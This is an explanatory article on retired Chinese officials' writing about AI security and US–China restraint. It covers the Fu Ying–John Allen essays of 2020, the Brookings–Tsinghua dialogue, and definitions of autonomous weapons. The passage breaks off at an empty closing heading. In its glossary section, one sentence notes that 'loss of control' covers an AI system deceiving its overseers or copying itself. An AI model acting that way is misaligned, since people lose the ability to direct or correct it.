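# Chinese Former Officials on AI Security and US–China Restraint

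## The writers, their texts and the terms they use

Since 2019, a small group of retired Chinese diplomats and military officers has written and spoken, often in English and for foreign audiences, about the dangers of artificial intelligence in the hands of rival powers. They argue that the rivalry between China and the United States makes AI more dangerous, and that both governments should accept restraint, meaning limits on building or using AI that a state adopts on its own or by agreement. The best known is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. In *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, Fu (2025) warned that if countries use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand."

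Foreign readers pay attention to these writers because they once spoke for the Chinese state, and because Fu also led unofficial talks with Americans on military AI. The two governments have since taken up the subject. Their officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

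### The writers

Fu Ying joined China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1978 and worked mainly on Asia. She went to Cambodia with a UN peacekeeping mission in 1992, became ambassador to the Philippines in 1998 and took over the ministry's Asian department in 2000. She was then ambassador to Australia (2004–2007), ambassador to the United Kingdom (2007–2009) and vice foreign minister (2009–2013). From 2013 to 2018 she chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and served as the Congress's spokesperson, a job that largely involved presenting Chinese policy to journalists. She is also the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of these dates come from CISS's biography of her, *FU Ying*.

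The label "former official" strictly fits only what Fu Ying has written since 2023. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Fu Ying*, a speaker biography, she stayed on as vice-chair of the same committee from 2018 to 2023. She was therefore a retired diplomat but a serving legislator when she gave her first notable remarks on AI in November 2019 and when she published with the American general John Allen in December 2020. The author notes under those two texts mention her old ministry post and her chair at CISS but not her seat in the legislature.

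Readers can easily confuse her with Fu Cong, who also speaks on AI, because they share the family name Fu, which comes first in Chinese. Fu Cong is China's permanent representative to the United Nations, and in May 2026 he co-chaired a meeting there on helping countries build AI capacity (Fudan University, *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation*, 2026). He is a serving ambassador, so what he says at such a meeting is a government position.

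John Allen, Fu's first American counterpart, is a retired four-star US Marine Corps general. He commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013 and later served as President Obama's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State, according to the World Bank's *John R. Allen*. He was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from November 2017 until he resigned on 12 June 2022 (Brookings, 2022). Xiao and Zhu (2024) mistakenly call him an admiral in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*.

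The two Chinese officers spent much of their careers in contact with foreign militaries and scholars. Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel, a rank just below major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He joined the PLA in 1979, worked mostly in the defence ministry's foreign affairs office from 1993, served as attaché in Namibia and finished as director of the ministry's Centre for Security Cooperation, according to CISS's *ZHOU Bo*. He is now a fellow at CISS and has published more than 180 essays and opinion pieces. Yao Yunzhu is a retired major general who joined the PLA in 1970 and earned a doctorate at its Academy of Military Science in 1998. Her subjects include nuclear strategy, arms control and relations between the Chinese and US militaries, and she served in the National People's Congress from 2003 to 2007, according to CISS's *YAO Yunzhu*. She once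 directed the academy's centre on defence relations with the United States and now advises the secretariat of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, an annual security conference, according to Peking University IISS's *YAO Yunzhu* (2025).

Nothing in these biographies suggests that Fu, Zhou or Yao ever ran an AI laboratory or a weapons programme. Their expertise is in diplomacy, deterrence and dealing with foreigners, so they are more reliable on those subjects than on what the technology can do.

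### What a retired official may say

Senior Chinese diplomats and military officers are almost always Communist Party members, so they remain under Party discipline after they retire. The Party's Central Committee issued guidelines on retired officials in May 2022, and the Organization Department, which manages the Party's personnel, explained them in a question-and-answer published by Xinhua, *中组部就加强新时代离退休干部党建工作意见答问*. Retired members, especially those who held leading posts, may not spread politically negative remarks, join illegal organisations or exploit their former rank. They must complete the required formalities before travelling abroad, so Beijing probably knows in advance when they attend a conference in Paris or Munich. If a retiree seems likely to break the rules, someone from the old workplace or the Party branch is supposed to speak to them early, and violations are punished.

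The guidelines also ban retired officials from *wangyi* about the Central Committee's major policies. Guo, in *Chinese Communist Party warns retired members not to make 'negative' political comments*, translated this as a ban on discussing policy "in an open manner", but the Chinese verb means something closer to commenting groundlessly or presumptuously. Retired officials may discuss policy in public, as long as they don't contradict it. The Organization Department wants them to do so, and asks them to use their experience and prestige, for instance by telling the story of the Party's achievements well.

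That leaves a former diplomat free to choose her subject, criticise Washington and propose technical ideas on which Beijing has taken no position. She can even criticise how China presents itself, as Fu did in 2019 when she said that China should publish more official translations of its policy documents and answer misunderstandings faster. She probably cannot say that China's own military AI programme adds to the danger, so a text's silence on that point is poor evidence of what its author thinks. The guidelines came after Fu's texts of 2019 and 2020, but she held office in the legislature at the time, which hardly left her freer to speak.

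Most of this writing originates at CISS or is reposted there. Tsinghua University founded CISS on 7 November 2018, and its aims include making policy suggestions to decision-makers, according to CISS's *Research*. It is a university centre with professors and research fellows, and it says its funding comes mainly from donations. CISS says on its website that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and its *Support Us* invites donors to help Chinese scholars "amplify China's voice" abroad. A deputy secretary of Tsinghua's Party committee heads CISS's management committee.

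A CISS paper is not a government statement, and the centre's people do not all agree. Zhou has said that China and the United States must keep AI out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a CISS scholar, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use there. But the centre is not a detached observer of Chinese policy and does not present itself as one.

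### The texts

Fu is credited with several kinds of text, and a sentence in an edited summary is weaker evidence of her views than one that she wrote and signed. CISS's *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* (2020) reads like an opinion article but, according to a note at the end, is an edited version of remarks she made on 21 November 2019 at the New Economy Forum, a conference in Beijing. Fu and Allen (2020) wrote *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* for print. Their two signed essays, on common norms for military AI, share a title and a short introduction but no joint argument. They appeared in Noema, a magazine published by the Berggruen Institute, which had helped to organise the talks that the essays describe.

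Three texts came out of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 within eight days. China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025) gave the main points of an exchange with journalists, some of them French. The warning about machines gaining the upper hand comes from the second text, a third-person summary of Fu Ying's remarks on the website China-US Focus. Zhao, in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, reported that Fu had addressed a closed-door panel, so outsiders have little to check the summary against. Fu (2025) then covered the same points in the first person in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*.

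The warning shows why it matters what kind of text a quotation comes from. In Paris, Fu presented it as her reply in 2019 to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It does not appear in the edited remarks from 2019, where she asks more mildly whether the two countries will "use the technology to undermine, even hurt, the other side". She may well have given the warning in the discussion that day, but anyone who dates it to 2019 is relying on her recollection.

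*Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu's most recent essay, is largely a review of *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, with a survey of Chinese policy attached. The essay has no date. It mentions a Chinese document of September 2025, yet it describes the European Union as still "advancing" its AI Act, which became law in 2024, and takes its research statistics from a 2022 report. Fu or an editor probably updated an older draft. The passage on the talks with Brookings also closely resembles one that Xiao and Zhu published in April 2024, which suggests shared drafting inside CISS.

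English readers can find some of Zhou's views on AI in CISS's *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*, a summary of a newspaper interview with a few lines on AI between passages on Ukraine and nuclear policy. The intended readers listed in the table are inferred from each text's language and venue.

| Date | Author | Where it appeared | Intended reader | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Fu Ying | Forum in Beijing; reposted by CISS in April 2020 | Business and policy audience | Edited remarks |
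| December 2020 | Fu and Allen | Noema | General readers of English | Two signed essays |
| April 2024 | Zhou Bo | South China Morning Post; summary by CISS | International newspaper readers | Interview summary |
| 14 February 2025 | Fu Ying | China Daily | Foreign readers, French ones first | Edited answers to journalists |
| 17 February 2025 | Fu | China-US Focus | Readers who follow relations between the two countries | Speech summary |
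| 21 February 2025 | Fu | CISS website | International policy readers | First-person essay |
| Undated, September 2025 or later | Fu | Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development | International policy readers | Book review and policy survey |

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary. Lu Chuanying, a scholar writing in the 2026 CISS report, stresses learning, reasoning and adaptation across domains. Fu's review mentions an AI pilot that beat experienced fighter pilots in a simulated dogfight. It was not AGI, because it could do nothing else. A system that could also draft a ceasefire and audit a defence budget would be a candidate. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields, for example by outperforming the best scientists, programmers and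 strategists at their own work. In 2019, Fu called superintelligence "still a way off".

Two claims about these systems recur in American policy debate. The imminence narrative is the claim that AGI or superintelligence is a few years away and that states must plan for it now. A minister who wants an emergency plan for AGI ready before the next election is acting on it. The dominance narrative is the claim that the country leading in advanced AI gains a lasting or decisive advantage, so leading becomes the main aim of policy. An official who opposes any limit on American AI because China might then gain a permanent lead is reasoning this way. Neither claim implies the other. Someone can expect AGI by 2029 but think rivals will copy it within months. It is also possible to think AGI is decades away and still want a permanent lead in military software.

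People disagree about who holds the second view. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, attributes the language of "winning the AI race" to Washington. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says the underlying belief is shared by Washington and Beijing, and that each treats AI as critical to a contest for supremacy.

Two states are in a security dilemma when one's defensive steps look threatening to the other, whose response leaves both less secure. For example, China might automate its missile defences because it fears an American first strike, and American planners might read this as preparation for a Chinese first strike and speed up their own programme. Allen used the term in 2020 for the way each country watches the other's AI-enabled weapons. A common remedy is the confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its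 forces. One example is the emergency hotline for AI incidents that Hass and Chan propose in a Brookings commentary, which would let each side ask in a crisis whether an attack was deliberate before responding.

Former officials usually discuss such steps in a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries, sometimes with government observers present. In February 2026, more than 40 people from the CISS and Brookings teams met in Munich for the fourteenth round of their talks on AI, according to CISS (2026). Some American practitioners define the term more narrowly. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, reserves "Track 2" for unofficial meetings without officials and uses "Track 1.5" when officials attend, even in an unofficial capacity. The talks between CISS and Brookings are close to the boundary between the two.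 Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, and during the first rounds the head of the Chinese side was also a senior member of China's legislature.

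## Fu Ying and John Allen's paired essays of 2020

Fu and Allen published separate essays in Noema on 17 December 2020. A proposal in Fu's essay is therefore not necessarily one that Allen endorses, and their accounts of what their teams had agreed differ slightly.

Both essays came out of three day-long meetings between Chinese and American experts, which the participants kept confidential until the essays appeared. According to CISS, the first took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and the second in Munich on 14 February 2020, during the city's annual security conference. The experts worked in groups in Beijing, and the two sides exchanged research results before they met again, according to CISS's *The Second Session of "China-US AI Security Dialogue" Held in Munich* (2020). The third meeting was held online in October 2020 because of the pandemic, with Tsinghua professor Li Bin leading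 the Chinese team. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, supported the project. CISS presented the project's preliminary results at a Tsinghua forum the day after the essays appeared (CISS 2020).

Allen lists four subjects that the experts discussed. Under "off-limits targets", they asked whether AI-enabled weapons, which use AI to find, choose or hit targets, need limits that other weapons don't, such as a list of forbidden targets or "AI-free zones". They discussed how proportionality and human oversight might stop a strike from escalating a conflict. Under "off-limits data", they asked what data armies may use to train such weapons, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. They also discussed what part the two countries should play in building international norms. Allen phrases all four as questions, and most go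 unanswered in both essays. Neither he nor Fu names a target that the two sides agreed to put off limits.

### Fu's case for regulation over a ban

Fu writes that countries will struggle to agree on a total ban on AI weapons and that any negotiations will drag on. Meanwhile, she argues, AI is developing so quickly that its military use is "all but inevitable". She concludes that it may be more practical to make the weapons comply with existing international law while governments work together to prevent accidents and misuse.

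Her forecast about the negotiations has held up. Since 2014 countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or limits particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" whose legal status is undecided. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

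Scholars associated with Fu have since put the point more cautiously. In *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared a total ban, an approach based on lessons from older arms control, and rules for how the technology develops. They expected none of these to prevail in the short term.

But even if a total ban is out of reach, governments could go beyond existing law by banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for this in November 2026, with a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

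In April 2018, before Fu wrote her essay, China's delegation also called for a new protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, put the number of countries in favour of a ban at 26. Fu attributes the demand for a ban to "some experts and scholars" and never mentions her own government's proposal.

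Fu's claim that militarization is nearly inevitable is weaker than her forecast about the talks. The speed of research shows what armies could do with AI, but governments, including those in Beijing and Washington, still decide what to buy. In April 2020, between the second and third meetings, Brookings published *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020). The paper described significant Chinese investment in robotics, drone swarms and other military uses of AI, but warned that outsiders find it difficult to judge how sophisticated the results are. Fu writes as if militarization happened to countries without their choosing it. At the Tsinghua forum the next day, the South China Morning Post reported, she attributed the claim to "experts" and called for an inclusive international governance committee, which her essay does not propose.

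### Fu's three dangers and her five levels

The dangers Fu describes are technical. One is that an attacker may be unable to confine a strike to its target, because AI has unresolved defects. She doubts that existing systems can reliably distinguish military targets from civilian ones or limit indirect damage, and a strike that kills many civilians could widen a war.

Another problem is the data. An AI system learns from examples, so skewed examples produce skewed advice. A rival could also tamper with the examples. If a country's reconnaissance software learned from contaminated images, it might report tanks where there are only tractors, and a commander might move troops to meet an attack that no one was planning.

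Fu calls collaboration between people and machines "the ultimate challenge". Software has no intuition or sense of responsibility, and its users often can't see how it reached an answer. In a crisis, officers would have to trust or overrule a recommendation without knowing whether it was based on common sense or a statistical accident. She thinks these weaknesses will increase the risk of escalation.

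In all three cases the danger comes from machines that are too limited for the job. Neither Fu nor Allen discusses AGI. Fu, at least, seems to have left it out on principle, because she had argued in an earlier text that any discussion of AI and international relations should stick to technologies "that we know of" (quoted in Stanley Center 2020). This makes her case stronger in one respect, since contaminated training data would endanger a commander whether or not AGI arrives.

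Some of Fu's remedies are more precise than others. She wants armies to limit the damage of AI-guided strikes, to check how they collect and label training data, and to keep human commanders in charge of judgements about necessity and balance. She says the amount of training data should "reach a certain scale" but gives no figure. She also wants countries to ban decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would outlaw every AI decision aid, because she says no AI can reproduce a human sense of responsibility. She probably means systems designed without regard to risk, but negotiators would need wording that makes this clear.

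The most concrete idea in Fu's essay is the Chinese team's proposal to grade weapons by their autonomy. She gives five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Governments could then say what a person must do at each level, instead of arguing about whether a weapon is "autonomous".

Fu names the levels but doesn't define them, so a reader can't tell a semi-automated weapon from a partially automated one. The names resemble those for levels of automation in self-driving cars, which are useful because engineers have specified who watches the road at each level and who takes over when the system fails. A scale for weapons would have to specify who picks the target, who approves the strike and who can call it off. It would probably need a separate grade for each task, because an officer can still choose the target for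 a missile that steers itself entirely.

### Allen's case for agreeing early

Allen worries more about the lack of communication between the two governments than about flaws in the software. He writes that they had held no sustained talks on AI and national security, and that direct communication had broken down on other subjects too. Without such contact, he argues, the security dilemma between them had worsened. He says the meetings were meant first to learn how each side makes decisions about AI-enabled weapons, and second to find common norms where possible.

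He then reports what the two teams had in common. Both worried that systems based on machine learning fail in ways nobody expects, that their speed could escalate a conflict before anyone intervenes, and that they could spread to armed groups outside state control. Both wanted more testing and more research into AI whose reasoning people can follow. Beyond this, they affirmed three things:

- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, above all with distinction (the duty to attack only military targets) and proportionality. Developers as well as operators should receive training and bear responsibility.
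- The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- The two sides should hold further talks.

The part about developers is the most specific. It would hold the engineers who built a weapon responsible as well as the officer who launches it, although Allen doesn't specify a penalty or court. The meaning of the affirmation on oversight depends almost entirely on what "appropriate" means.

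Allen's strongest argument is about timing. Serious debate about cybersecurity began only after countries had built a global network and others had exploited it. In 2020, he writes, most AI-enabled weapons were still immature and few were in wide use. An army will be reluctant to give up such weapons once it has paid for them and written them into its war plans, so governments should agree on limits before then.

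Allen doesn't address a difficulty with setting limits early. Before a weapon exists, nobody knows exactly what to limit, and a government that expects to be ahead has little reason to accept limits. Waiting also has drawbacks, which may already be showing. Løvold reported that the director of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, said in November 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI for targeting. She is an advocate, but if she is right, much of the opportunity that Allen described has gone.

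### Where the two essays differ

Fu expects AI to be militarized, while Allen says that "a runaway arms race is not inevitable". These views are compatible, because countries could field AI weapons without racing to do so. Their accounts of what the teams agreed are harder to reconcile. Fu reports that both sides agreed on the need for military restraint. Allen's three affirmations cover law, oversight and more talks, and he uses the word "restraints" only later, in his own argument. He doesn't mention the five levels, which Fu presents only as a Chinese proposal, though the American experts may have liked the idea.

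Fu and Allen also use "proportionality" for different rules. Fu starts from the UN Charter, under which a state defending itself must match the scale of its force to the seriousness of the attack. Allen pairs proportionality with distinction, which suggests he means the law on how armies fight. That law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, whichever side started the war. Fu also touches on this second rule when she warns against excessive collateral damage. Even so, two delegations could agree to a sentence about proportionality but have different understandings of what it commits them to.

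Fu wants the two governments to open official talks, translate and exchange documents, and encourage academic exchanges. She says China is ready to cooperate, citing Xi Jinping's proposal for a G20 meeting on AI, Foreign Minister Wang Yi's initiative on data security, and a 2018 white paper on AI standards with four ethical principles. More than 30 academic and industry organisations wrote the white paper under the supervision of a standards institute, according to DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018). As Fu describes them, none of the three limits a Chinese weapon. She addresses her demands to "countries" and makes none specifically of Beijing.

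Allen makes no comparable case for Washington's good faith, and he doesn't name an American programme that he would limit. He asks both governments, and the experts around them, to look for practical steps now rather than later.

### An invented case: the radar beside the dam

In an invented case, country B has placed an air-defence radar 150 metres from a dam, with a town downstream. An officer of country A marks a search area of ten square kilometres, sets a munition to look for radars and launches it. The munition circles for up to an hour, compares its camera images with a trained model and dives at the closest match. The officer can call it off while the radio link works, but B's army jams the link for part of the flight. The developers trained the model on radars in open country, so nobody knows how often it would mistake the machinery on top of a dam for a radar.

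| Proposal | Would forbid | Would allow | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with existing law (both authors) | A launch likely to cause excessive civilian deaths | A strike with a warhead too small to breach the dam | How to estimate the harm when the error rate is unknown |
| A list of off-limits targets (raised in the talks) | An attack on the dam, if dams are on the list | An attack on the radar | Whether the list protects a dam from attacks on its neighbours |
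| An AI-free zone around dams (an example of a zone the talks could have considered) | This munition | A bomb that a pilot aims at the same radar | How wide the zone is |
| Appropriate human oversight (Allen) | A launch without any human involvement | A strike on a radar that the officer has confirmed by eye | Whether marking a search area is enough |
| A ban on corrupting training data (raised in the talks) | Planting false images in A's training set so that radars pass for pump houses | Defending the radar with guns | Whether a decoy that A later photographs counts as corruption |
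| Five levels of autonomy (the Chinese team) | Nothing, until governments attach duties to the levels | Everything, for the same reason | Which level this munition belongs to |

Existing law is less uniform than either essay suggests. With narrow exceptions, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, forbids attacks on military targets near a dam if the attacks may release the water and cause severe civilian losses. China has joined the protocol, but the United States signed it and never ratified it. The United States would judge the strike by the general rule on excessive harm. If A were China, its lawyers would have to ask whether the dam might burst, while American lawyers could also weigh the radar's military importance.

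Under Fu's rule about self-defence, whether A may destroy B's air defences also depends on the attack A is answering. The strike might be disproportionate if B had fired a few shells across the border but acceptable if B had bombed A's capital, even though the danger to the town would be the same.

An AI-free zone is the only proposal in the table that gives a soldier a clear rule, but it may be a bad one. If a pilot's bomb is less accurate than the AI-guided munition, an AI-free zone around a dam makes a flood more likely. Fu's point about untested software supports the zone, however, since nobody in this case has measured how accurate the munition is there.

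### China's definition at the UN talks

At the UN, China had taken a much looser position on human control of such weapons than Fu's essay might suggest. In April 2018 it submitted a paper that defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, which Kania (2018) quotes. The weapon carries enough explosive to kill, operates without human intervention or control during the whole task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", and learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

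The munition at the dam has only the first feature. An officer chose where it would search, and he can call it off for part of the flight. It attacks only what its model classifies as a radar, and it learns nothing in flight. Kania immediately saw that a weapon with an emergency stop, or with even limited human involvement, would fall outside the definition. She thought a ban on such terms could be symbolic while implicitly legitimizing every weapon it didn't cover. On the day the Chinese delegation called for a ban, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

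It is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five features, because commanders don't want weapons that they can't stop and that attack regardless of target. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to such weapons would add very little. Kania expected the Chinese military to avoid them because it highly values central control.

China kept the five features when it revised its position. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) describes weapons with all five as "unacceptable", and countries could prohibit these by treaty. A second class of "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control at all times. People must be able to suspend them at any moment, and each country would set its own rules for them.

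This is an improvement on 2018, since China now attached a condition to the weapons it would not ban. But many weapons fit neither class. While B jams the radio link, the officer can't suspend the munition, so it isn't acceptable, but it also doesn't have all five features, so it isn't unacceptable. The 2022 paper contains no rule for it. China had been softer on this point a year after Fu's essay, when the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked only that countries make "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). China's *Working paper* (2025) refers back to its earlier positions and contains no new definition.

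Other definitions cover more weapons. In 2022 seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A weapon could fall under that ban without killing indiscriminately or learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Views on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) gives the broadest definition, which includes any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. That definition would cover the munition as soon as it starts searching.

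China has a reasonable argument for a narrow ban. The Red Cross definition also covers some weapons already in service, so a ban based on it would require armies to give up weapons they rely on, and they would refuse. China's model is the treaty on blinding lasers, and a ban on a few extreme weapons might at least pass by consensus. But the munition at the dam is the kind of weapon Fu worries about, with uncertain software and a commander who may lose control of it. If the five-level scale were used only to identify weapons for China's ban, the ban would not cover the first four levels or most of the fifth.

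### Verification, and what the authors could reply

Neither Fu nor Allen discusses how the two governments would verify an agreement that a person must confirm every target. Neither government could easily check that the other complied, because a munition that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but to verify this agreement they would need access to the code and some assurance that the same code was used in the field. Armies guard this information closely. Records of a strike might show afterwards who approved it, if the side that launched it were willing to hand them over.

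Fu and Allen have a fair reply to the objection that their thresholds are vague, and much of it is already in their essays. Fu writes that a threshold for human involvement "needs to be determined", so she knows she hasn't supplied one. Allen says the shared understandings belong to the experts and not necessarily to their governments, and he hopes officials will work out practical steps over time. Two teams of unofficial experts who had met for three days in total could hardly have written a treaty, but they could show their governments which questions were worth discussing. In later rounds, the two sides did turn to defining terms.

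That reply is less convincing on verification, because neither author listed it among the things for officials to work out. Allen's call for more testing and evaluation comes closest. Testing would help country A find out that its munition confuses radars with dam machinery, but country B would learn this only if A shared the results.

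## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue after 2020

By CISS's count, the dialogue that Fu and Allen started had reached 14 rounds by June 2026. Xiao and Zhu say the teams held about two rounds a year even when relations between the two governments were at their worst. The teams met in third countries when they could travel, including three times in Munich between 2024 and 2026, and kept both governments informed.

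Allen left Brookings in 2022, and Colin Kahl took over the American team. Kahl was undersecretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, and he introduced the project's work at a public event in January 2025, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the talks (2024) does not name Fu in its list of the Chinese team, although the list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Most of the published Chinese work now comes from Xiao Qian and other academics, who are continuing a project that former officials started. Their papers are therefore only indirect evidence of what Fu's generation of officials thinks.

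However, the Chinese team includes people with military ties. The working group behind Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. Their presence gives the Americans some contact with Chinese military thinking and may be one reason the Chinese definitions stay so close to official documents.

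Participants describe the results modestly. Xiao said in January 2025 that the teams had achieved their original aims, mainly to open a channel of communication and build some mutual understanding, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. On the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass called progress "jagged" because some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others achieved a lot. R. David Edelman, another American participant, said the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. He thinks they are useful partly because governments can deny any connection with an idea they dislike.

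### Invented scenarios

The teams had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they invented scenarios. Xiao and Zhu write that these covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle. They don't describe what happens in the scenarios, but report that experts on both sides stressed the importance of people in managing a crisis.

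Invented cases let officials and officers from rival countries discuss what they would do without revealing anything about real systems. A Chinese colonel, for example, can talk about how he would respond to a fictional submarine drone. But because the participants choose what goes wrong in the story, they may miss the failure that matters. An expert's answer in a Munich hotel is also weak evidence of what a commander would do with ten minutes to decide.

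According to Tsinghua CISS, the teams planned in 2024 for a working group to simulate typical uses of military AI, identify what makes them dangerous, develop rules and emergency procedures, and publish its principles for designing scenarios. CISS's June 2026 summary of the project's output listed research reports and glossaries but no collection of scenarios.

### Two glossaries

The terminology work is much better documented publicly. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides had reached what CISS calls a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao and Zhu call this consensus. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation funds the talks, spoke of a "common glossary".

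In 2024 the teams published a pair of glossaries, one written by each side. The headings match closely, but the definitions under them often differ. The experts had probably agreed on which words to define, and perhaps on what each side meant by them, but not on shared definitions. Neither glossary is binding. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts note that none of their definitions is official. The Chinese experts took many of theirs from military dictionaries, national standards and China's papers for the UN.

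Each side has now issued three instalments. The later ones deal with risk and are getting shorter, and the most recent on each side covers a single term. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 risk terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Xiao and Zhu admit that the teams could not agree on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The glossaries help to explain why. The Chinese experts define an intelligent weapon as one whose AI, sensors and automation give it some ability to make decisions and to recognise, track and attack targets. Under the same heading, the Americans instead define the intelligence of an unmanned system as its "contextual autonomous capability", which depends on how difficult its missions and surroundings are and how little it needs people.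 For the Americans, intelligence is therefore close to a measure of autonomy, while for the Chinese it is the technology that makes some autonomy possible.

The distinction between autonomy and AI matters for arms control. A sea mine that explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field doesn't need anyone to choose its target, but it may contain no AI. A program that ranks targets for a general may contain a lot of AI but can't fire at anything. A limit on autonomy could cover the mine but not the program, and a limit on AI would do the opposite. Xiao and Zhu suggest grading weapons on both qualities, then using public information to place existing weapons on the scale. This would improve on the five levels that Fu listed in 2020 without defining them, but the two sides would first have to agree on what the qualities are.

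### What three definitions would cover

The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. The Chinese experts follow their government in distinguishing "unacceptable" weapons, which have all five of the extreme features that China listed at the UN, from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control.

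Suppose the two navies agreed to announce any autonomous weapon before sending it into the South China Sea. An American destroyer has a gun that shoots down incoming missiles automatically while a sailor stands by to stop it. The American definition covers this gun, so the navy must announce it. A Chinese captain with the same gun could decline to announce it, arguing that the agreement was meant only for the unacceptable class and that his gun falls outside that class because a sailor can stop it. The negotiators could prevent this by naming the class they meant, which is a good reason to have the glossaries.

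The Chinese experts say that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. They take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon does at critical points, such as when verifying the target and before the strike. Under the American entry, operators must decide consciously and have enough information to know that the attack is lawful, and the weapon must have been properly designed and tested.

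These definitions can give opposite results. An officer who receives 60 targets an hour and approves each one after a few seconds satisfies the Chinese wording, since a person has confirmed every strike. He probably fails the American test, because he can't know much about any of the targets. Another officer sends a well-tested munition against a group of warships in empty ocean and lets it choose which ship to hit. She may pass the American test, but she fails the Chinese one if nobody confirms the final target. So the Chinese definition can be the stricter one, even though the ban China proposes is narrow.

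The American experts use "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang applies the term when people can't effectively supervise and intervene in the system, or when it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives". He also includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI.

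If the two governments promised to report every loss of control over a military AI system by hotline within an hour, Li's definition would require far more calls than the American one. Under Li's definition, a surveillance drone that mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol vessel is out of control because it has failed to do what people intended, even if its operator notices and recalls it five minutes later. The American definition would not count this as a loss of control. Officers would soon lose interest in a hotline that rang for every such mistake, but a narrow definition might delay a call until a fault had become an emergency.

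Li also suggests applying to AI, by analogy, two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as financing, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. A munition that chooses its own target might be under overall control but not effective control, because nobody ordered that particular attack. The glossary doesn't specify which test to use, so governments would have to decide which one they meant.

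### The joint paper of 2025

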